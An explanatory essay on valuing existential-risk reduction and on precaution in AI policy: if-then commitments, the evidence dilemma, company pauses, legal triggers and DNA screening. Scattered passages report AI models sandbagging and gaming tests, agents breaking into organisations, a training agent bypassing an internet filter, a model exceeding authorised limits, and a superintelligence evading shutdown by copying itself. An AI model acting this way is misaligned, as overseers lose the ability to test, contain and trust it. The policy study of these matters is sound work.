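In this calculation, halving the risk is worth the same whether the risk is high or low, because the future is worth more when the risk is lower. Halving a 20% risk raises the chance of survival by ten percentage points. The future is then worth five centuries, so the reduction is worth half a century. Halving a 2% risk raises the chance of survival by only one point, but the future is worth fifty centuries, so the reduction is also worth half a century.

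Reducing this century's risk can still be worth a great deal. If a century is worth ten billion lives, a 1% reduction is worth 100 million lives. But an action that affects only this century's risk cannot be worth more than one extra century, so a tiny reduction is not automatically better than helping people today. Removing a trillionth of the risk, for example, would be worth a hundredth of a life.

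A later version of the argument, *High risk, low reward*, also considers a future in which value grows steadily, so that the tenth century is worth ten times the first. Cutting this century's extinction risk by 10% is then worth half as much as the present century if the risk is 20% per century, and fifty times as much if it is 0.2%. A higher estimate of the risk therefore makes the same 10% cut less valuable.

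### The "time of perils"

The result changes if the danger is temporary. Under the "time of perils" hypothesis, often attributed to the astronomer Carl Sagan, humanity is going through an unusually dangerous period and will be much safer if it survives. If so, surviving this century brings people closer to a long, safe future.

The table shows the value, in centuries, of reducing this century's risk by a tenth. The risk is 20% per century until the dangerous period ends.

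| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

Prevention is extremely valuable only if the dangerous period is short and the period after it is very safe. If the danger lasts fifty centuries, humanity has about a one in 70,000 chance of surviving it, and making one of those centuries a little safer barely helps.

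Thorstad doubts that the danger will pass quickly. Pessimists think the risk is high because people keep inventing more destructive technologies, and future inventions will probably be even more powerful. Preventing mirror bacteria, for example, would not protect anyone from whatever biologists learn to build in the next century. Anyone who expects safety soon has to explain why people will learn to handle new dangers faster than they create them.

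Thorstad is unconvinced by the usual explanations of how the risk will fall. Ord hopes that humanity will become wiser, but says little about how this would greatly reduce the risk. Aschenbrenner argues that richer societies will spend more on safety. Thorstad replies that new technology causes most of the danger, and that safety research can itself be dangerous. For example, a system for deflecting asteroids could also send one towards Earth. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids and volcanoes, but for a long time it would do little against hostile AI or a disease that travellers could carry.

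The main gap in his argument is that he sets aside the possibility that advanced AI could end the dangerous period, perhaps by managing all the other risks. Some people who fear AI expect this to happen if its developers succeed in making it safe. They may be wrong, but if they are right, the high risk from AI would not be a reason to expect equally high risks later.

Uncertainty also weakens his conclusion. Suppose someone thinks there is only a 10% chance that the danger will last two centuries and then fall to 0.01%. Reducing this century's risk by a tenth would then be worth at least 10% × 160 = 16 centuries on average.

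### Acting on tiny probabilities

Multiplying a possible gain by its probability can justify almost anything if the gain is large enough. An action with a one in a million chance of saving a trillion future lives would save a million lives on average, even though it would almost certainly achieve nothing. Philosophers call it fanaticism to let tiny chances of enormous gains outweigh everything else.

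*The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) takes this reasoning to its limit. It treats harm that lasts forever as infinite, so even a tiny chance of it outweighs any finite benefit. But then a 1% chance of it is as bad as a 50% chance, since the expected harm is infinite in both cases. Sunstein's objection also applies, since the rule would forbid any precaution that carried its own small risk of such harm.

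Putting a finite price on extinction avoids this problem, but the price is hard to choose. The American judge Richard Posner used $600 trillion when he assessed a particle accelerator that some people feared could destroy the Earth, and concluded that the experiment might not be worth running. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) calls his analysis fragile. He had valued each life at $50,000 and doubled the total to allow for future people. If he had used the $7 million per life used in road safety policy, his price for extinction would have been 140 times as high.

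Some people who work on existential risk are trying to reduce a risk they consider large. Ord, for example, estimates the risk from AI at one in ten. A single donation makes only a tiny difference to that risk, but so does a single donation to any large project. If a billion-dollar programme lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points, a $1,000 gift's share of that is a one-in-a-billion reduction in the probability of catastrophe. The worry about fanaticism is more serious if the whole programme has almost no chance of working, and nobody can say whether that is true of some research on hypothetical future AI systems.

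### Measures that help now and later

People can avoid part of this dispute by choosing precautions that are useful today. Better disease surveillance is perhaps the clearest example. Shulman and Thornley describe a network that would test American rivers and wastewater for unusual changes in genetic material. It could detect both natural and engineered outbreaks, even if no one knew in advance which microbe to look for. It would cost about $18 billion to set up and about $10 billion a year to run. Better protective equipment and safer laboratories would also help against both kinds of outbreak.

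Reporting AI incidents could have similar benefits. A company that reports a break-in by its AI agents helps the victims respond and shows other developers what their own systems may do. Such reports could also give earlier warning of a more serious loss of control. Reporting rules burden developers, but the information is valuable even if superintelligence never arrives.

Other precautions do conflict with present needs. Strict limits on research can delay treatments for people who are already ill, as the American ban on strep A vaccine trials did for decades. A long delay in AI raises the same problem, according to Bostrom's calculation for people now alive. Researchers who study hidden goals in AI systems also have less time to work on bias, although some methods for testing models may help with both.

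The conflict is sharpest when almost all the benefit would go to future people. For example, a government could build isolated underground colonies whose residents would rebuild civilisation after a disaster, but these refuges would do little for the taxpayers who funded them. Shulman and Thornley suggest that longtermists try to persuade the public to support such refuges, and that governments build only as much as people alive today are willing to pay for.

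## Can commitments triggered by evidence solve the timing problem?

Many precautions are hard to justify because people have to take them before they know whether the danger is real. One solution is to agree on a precaution now but carry it out only if evidence of the danger appears. An if-then commitment is a promise to adopt a given safeguard, or to stop, if a technology reaches a stated capability threshold.

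In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, Karnofsky (2024) explains why such commitments could appeal to people who disagree about AI. People who expect a dangerous capability soon can expect strong safeguards soon, while people who doubt it will ever arrive can expect little more than testing to be required. Karnofsky helped develop the idea in 2023. He is married to Anthropic's president and discloses a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

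### What an if-then commitment needs

Karnofsky's main example is an AI that could replace an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. It crosses the threshold if it would give a malicious person a substantial chance, such as 10%, of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. He imagines this person having a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no special expertise.

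If a model crosses this threshold, its developer may release it only in a form that reliably withholds the advice. The developer must also store the model's weights where terrorists are very unlikely to steal them. A company that cannot do both should not release the model or even keep it. Such a commitment needs four things:

1. a threshold that people can measure
2. a test that shows a model is approaching the threshold early enough
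3. safeguards that are ready by the time the model crosses it
4. somebody who can make the company keep its promise

Measuring the threshold directly would mean asking people to build a weapon. Researchers can use a harmless substitute, as Hong and colleagues did when they tested beginners in a laboratory. But that trial used models from mid-2025, and companies already had newer ones when its results came out in 2026. Written tests are faster but show less. A model that fails an easy biology exam probably can't guide somebody through making a weapon, but one that passes may or may not be able to. Some thresholds in biology are much clearer, such as whether a laboratory has a working mirror ribosome.

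Karnofsky suggests leaving a buffer, so that the safeguard is required before a model reaches the dangerous level. Choosing the size of the buffer requires a forecast of how fast models will improve. Suppose a safeguard takes twelve months to build and the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete doubles every eight months, as AISI once estimated. Work then has to start when models can complete tasks about 35% as long as those at the dangerous level, or one and a half doublings below it. If the length instead doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI later estimated, models cross the same buffer in about seven months, and the safeguard is ready about five months too late.

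The safeguards may also be hard to build. Users can often get around a model's refusal to answer dangerous questions, and anyone who has the weights can remove the refusals. A commitment at least gives a company a reason to hire security staff and start building safeguards before the threshold is close.

Karnofsky did not expect voluntary promises to stop companies from racing towards large profits. He thought they could serve as trials for later regulation, with outside auditors checking compliance. He also thought if-then commitments would suit sudden catastrophes better than harms that build up through many small incidents. In a follow-up paper, Karnofsky (2024) proposed thresholds for other dangers.

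### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes the timing problem as an "evidence dilemma". AI improves quickly, but evidence about its risks emerges slowly. Governments may entrench ineffective measures if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, which does not recommend particular policies.

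The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), suggested that early warning systems and company safety frameworks might reduce the dilemma. Some frameworks require a safeguard when there is new evidence of danger, while others require a developer to show that a model is safe before releasing it. If a test is inconclusive, the first kind of framework allows the release and the second stops it.

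Suppose 10 of 100 models are dangerous. A test identifies six of them, clears 63 of the 90 safe models, and gives unclear results for the remaining four dangerous models and 27 safe ones. If extra safeguards were required only for models shown to be dangerous, four dangerous models would be released without them. If safeguards were required for every model not shown to be safe, all ten dangerous models would have them, but so would 27 safe models that don't need them.

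Unclear results are a growing problem. Bengio and colleagues found that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and exploit flaws in the tests. In experiments, some models have also performed worse in tests than elsewhere. A company could therefore follow its commitment exactly and still miss a dangerous capability.

### The case against demanding evidence first

Because of this uncertainty, some politicians and researchers want stronger evidence before governments regulate AI. When California's governor vetoed a bill on catastrophic AI risks in 2024, he said regulation must be based on "empirical evidence and science". Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that too high a standard of evidence can prevent people from getting that evidence.

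One reason is that companies hold much of the evidence. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users, and Microsoft never published a report explaining the technical and organisational choices that led to this. Lawyers also commonly advise companies not to write down the dangers of their products, because the documents could be used against them in court.

Another reason is that a good record can be misleading when disasters are rare. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine flights before it broke apart in 1986. If every flight had carried a 10% chance of disaster, the chance of nine successes in a row would still have been about 39%.

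Casper and colleagues also point out that, to delay regulation, tobacco and fossil fuel companies called for more research. They found that five of the seventeen researchers behind one prominent call for evidence-based AI policy had undisclosed ties to companies that regulation might affect. Such conflicts of interest are a reason to check calls for more evidence carefully, but they don't make the arguments wrong.

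Their solution depends on distinguishing substantive rules from process rules. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with AI, as a ban on an ingredient limits what food companies may sell. Process rules govern how developers work, and are more like food labelling requirements. Casper and colleagues accept that scientific uncertainty can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because process rules produce information and usually cost much less.

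They list fifteen such measures, including registering advanced models, reporting incidents, protecting whistleblowers and having outsiders assess risks. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine of the fifteen and the United States one. In August 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also called for more transparency and reporting from developers of the most advanced AI.

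This is a strong argument for collecting evidence early, but it does not settle what people should do with that evidence. A government could receive excellent reports for years without agreeing on when a company must stop. Casper and colleagues address the opposite worry, that reporting rules will lead to heavier regulation. They reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded officials that it was needed.

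### Will there be chances to step in?

A more optimistic view is that people will have several opportunities to stop a dangerous AI, so they need not commit themselves now. Swoboda and colleagues call this the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument and reconstruct it as follows:

1. A superintelligent AI could threaten humanity only after people had passed several checkpoints. They would have to build it, give up control of the resources it needs, automate the whole economy and give it access to weapons. They would also have to fail to switch it off.
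2. At each checkpoint, people can step in.
3. Therefore, people can prevent the threat by making the right decisions.

The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote that the way to deal with a malevolent, all-powerful computer is not to build one. Others note that an AI would at first depend on people for electricity and chips, so it would have reason to keep people alive.

Swoboda and colleagues think that people who rely on the later checkpoints underestimate superintelligence. An AI that is far better than people at planning, persuasion and hacking could earn money, break into weapons systems and copy itself to many places before anyone tried to switch it off. This argument follows fairly directly from the definition of superintelligence. It is less convincing for weaker systems that might still be dangerous, which could depend on scarce chips and make mistakes that people notice.

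Swoboda and colleagues find the checkpoint before superintelligence more promising, but it requires people to recognise that they are about to build something dangerous and agree not to build it. New abilities can appear unexpectedly, and companies have a financial reason to play down the risks. Since no leading AI company joined the pause proposed in 2023, Swoboda and colleagues doubt that companies would show more restraint later, when they had more to gain.

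OpenAI and Anthropic did pause some of their work in 2026, which weakens that last prediction somewhat. But they paused only after their agents had broken into other organisations, and a checkpoint is of little use if people notice it only after passing it.

### Resilience instead of early limits

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject drastic early limits on AI. They compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because companies have to turn new models into products, reorganise their work and satisfy safety regulators. Factories gained little from electricity for almost forty years, until their owners redesigned them around it.

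In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it took up at most 3.5% of working hours. Adoption still looks gradual. The share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% over eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026).

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to use this time to build resilience, which means acting in advance to limit the damage a harm can do. Many of their recommended measures, such as early warning systems, incident reporting and more technical expertise in government, would help whether or not AI becomes superintelligent. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few companies, because a single leak or a cheaper training method could defeat the restriction, and society would be unprepared.

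They admit that some measures could reduce one risk while increasing another. Making powerful models widely available, for example, could help people defend themselves against criminals who use AI, but it could also make a superintelligence harder to control. For now they recommend cautiously promoting wide access, while preparing to change course if AI develops differently than they expect.

Slow adoption by ordinary companies does not slow down an attacker, who has no staff to retrain or regulators to satisfy. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge this in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a May 2026 follow-up published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue against restricting models because freely available ones are at most a few months behind the best, so restrictions would gain no more time than that.

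A head start of a few months can still be valuable. Four months is enough if software companies need three to fix the flaws that a new model can find, but not if hospitals need two years to update their systems. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing models before release could give defenders useful time. They also concede that American governments have a poor record of investing in resilience.

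Their argument is strongest for misuse that people can survive and learn from. It is weaker for accidents inside AI companies, because the break-ins of 2026 happened during tests, before slow adoption could offer any protection.

### Safeguards and thresholds in 2025 and 2026

In 2024, Karnofsky cited three leading companies with published frameworks. OpenAI promised to stop developing a model if its risk remained "critical" even with safeguards. Anthropic promised to pause as needed until its safeguards were adequate. Google DeepMind said it would pause or take other precautions, but did not specify which safeguards each threshold required. According to Bengio and colleagues, twelve companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025.

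The first thresholds that companies acted on were biological. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards in May 2025, and OpenAI did the same with its ChatGPT agent in July. Both companies acted because their tests could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, although neither had proved that it had.

Whether the companies acted early or late depends on the test. OpenAI's o3 had matched the virologists on a written exam in April, three months before OpenAI first treated a model as having "High" biological capability. But the laboratory trial found no clear benefit for beginners. The companies did act before any publicly known biological attack that used these models.

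The cyber thresholds worked less well. In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model with "High" cyber capability, according to the model's system card. Five months later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Restrictions on customers could not have prevented the attack, because OpenAI was running the agents itself.

On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased Astra model had reached the "Critical" level, and Reuters reported that the company had paused internal work that did not meet stricter controls. OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September and began a limited release two days later. According to Axios, only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. OpenAI imposed these limits before public access but after the capability existed inside the company.

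Anthropic weakened its promise to pause in its new Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In 2024, Karnofsky had discussed a similar "escape clause" that would let a company abandon its commitments if a less careful rival was close to building more capable models.

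There is a good argument for such a clause, since a careful company that stops alone may let a careless one go first. But if every leading company has such a clause and sees a rival close behind, none of them has to stop. The commitment is therefore weakest in a close race, which is also when racing models predict that companies will take the fewest precautions.

Anthropic nevertheless paused some work that summer, after its models had breached three organisations. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, it said it had halted external cyber evaluations and suspended some higher-risk training for several weeks.

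OpenAI's pauses also mostly reacted to events. On 18 August it announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. On 20 September, an agent in training got past an internet filter and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI stopped that training run and then paused all other use of its most capable models with software tools, including further training. It said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

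Later that month, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. This was the clearest case of a company stopping a release before the public could use the model. A threshold based only on skill might have missed the problem, because it concerned how the model behaved.

| Case | Was the safeguard in place before the capability? | Was it in place before harm? |
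|---|---|---|
| Biological safeguards, 2025 | Disputed; depends on the test | Yes, as far as anyone knows |
| OpenAI's "High" cyber rating, February 2026 | Unclear; OpenAI acted as a precaution | Yes, but it did not prevent the July attack |
| Anthropic's pauses, summer 2026 | No | No, they followed three breaches |
| OpenAI's training pause, August 2026 | No | No, it followed the Hugging Face attack |
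| Limits on Astra, September 2026 | No, but before public release | Before public misuse, after the July attack |
| OpenAI's wider pause, September 2026 | No | No, it followed a failure of containment |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | No, but before public release | Yes, for the public |

These cases suggest that thresholds work better as conditions for releasing a model than as protection while a company trains and tests it. The companies in these cases also judged themselves, and outsiders can't tell how often a company saw a warning sign and carried on.

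The forum post *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* argues that AI companies have already passed thresholds that people would have set earlier. Its example is a hypothetical promise from 2020 to pause if AI behaved deceptively or pretended to share its developers' goals. Models have since done this or come close, so the post concludes that companies should pause now. In hindsight, it is easy to invent a promise that somebody would have broken, and people may also have learned that some early signs are less dangerous than they feared. But a company that relaxes a threshold after reaching it should explain what it has learned, since the change also benefits its business.

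### Laws that set triggers

A law can prevent a company from rewriting its promise whenever a competitor catches up. Several laws now have triggers, but these mostly depend on the size of a model or its developer rather than on a dangerous capability.

| Law | Main trigger | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties from August 2025 | More than 10²⁵ calculations in training | Test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents |
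| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | More than 10²⁶ calculations; the main duties apply to companies with over $500 million in annual revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework, and report serious incidents, usually within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Similar to California's | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours |

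California's law requires large developers to explain how they decide whether a model has catastrophic capabilities, and the state can fine a company that breaks its own framework. This gives voluntary commitments some legal force. But the company still chooses the thresholds and can revise them, so the law does not set the point at which the company must stop.

The amount of computation used to train a model is a rough guide to how dangerous it is. If the training computation needed to reach a given ability keeps falling threefold a year, a model that needs 10²⁶ calculations today would need about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years, which is below California's limit and barely above the EU's. After three years it would fall below both. Bengio and colleagues add that developers can also improve a model by letting it do more computation when it answers, which a limit on training computation does not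 cover.

Casper and colleagues still defend size limits for process rules. If a limit covers a harmless model, its developer has to do some unnecessary paperwork, which is minor compared with a missed catastrophe. Until regulators can test capabilities well, there may be no better trigger. This defence works for reporting duties but not for bans, where a mistake does much more harm. It also doesn't address small, capable models that fall below the limit.

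### DNA synthesis screening

Some safeguards do not need a trigger. For example, companies that sell DNA can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. These checks are useful whether the customer got help from an AI, a textbook or a human expert, so nobody has to decide first whether AI has crossed a threshold.

Karnofsky notes that strong enough restrictions on materials and technologies such as DNA synthesis might stop even someone with expert advice from making a weapon. Kapoor and Narayanan similarly recommend better screening because it also protects against attackers who don't use AI.

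AI can make screening harder by redesigning a dangerous protein so that its sequence looks unfamiliar. Microsoft researchers and their colleagues reported in *Science* in October 2025 that existing screening software missed many such designs. They worked with the software's developers on improvements before publishing, and the updated tools caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work. These improvements came before any known attack, but developers will have to keep updating the software as AI design tools get better.

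Screening also has to cover nearly every supplier. If nine out of ten screen their orders, a customer who chooses at random has a 90% chance of being checked, but an attacker can look for the one that doesn't screen. Voluntary screening is therefore much weaker than one would expect from the share of companies that participate. The Forecasting Research Institute's biosecurity panel assumed that the law required screening when it predicted that safeguards would greatly reduce the risk.
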